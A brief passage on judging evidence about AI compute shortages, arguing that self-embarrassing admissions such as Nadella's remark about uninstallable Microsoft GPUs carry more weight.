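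Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Nadella, for example, had little to gain from admitting that Microsoft had GPUs it could not install. Evidence of a chip shortage would be equally persuasive if a cloud company admitted that it had paid for finished, powered buildings but had no servers to put in them.
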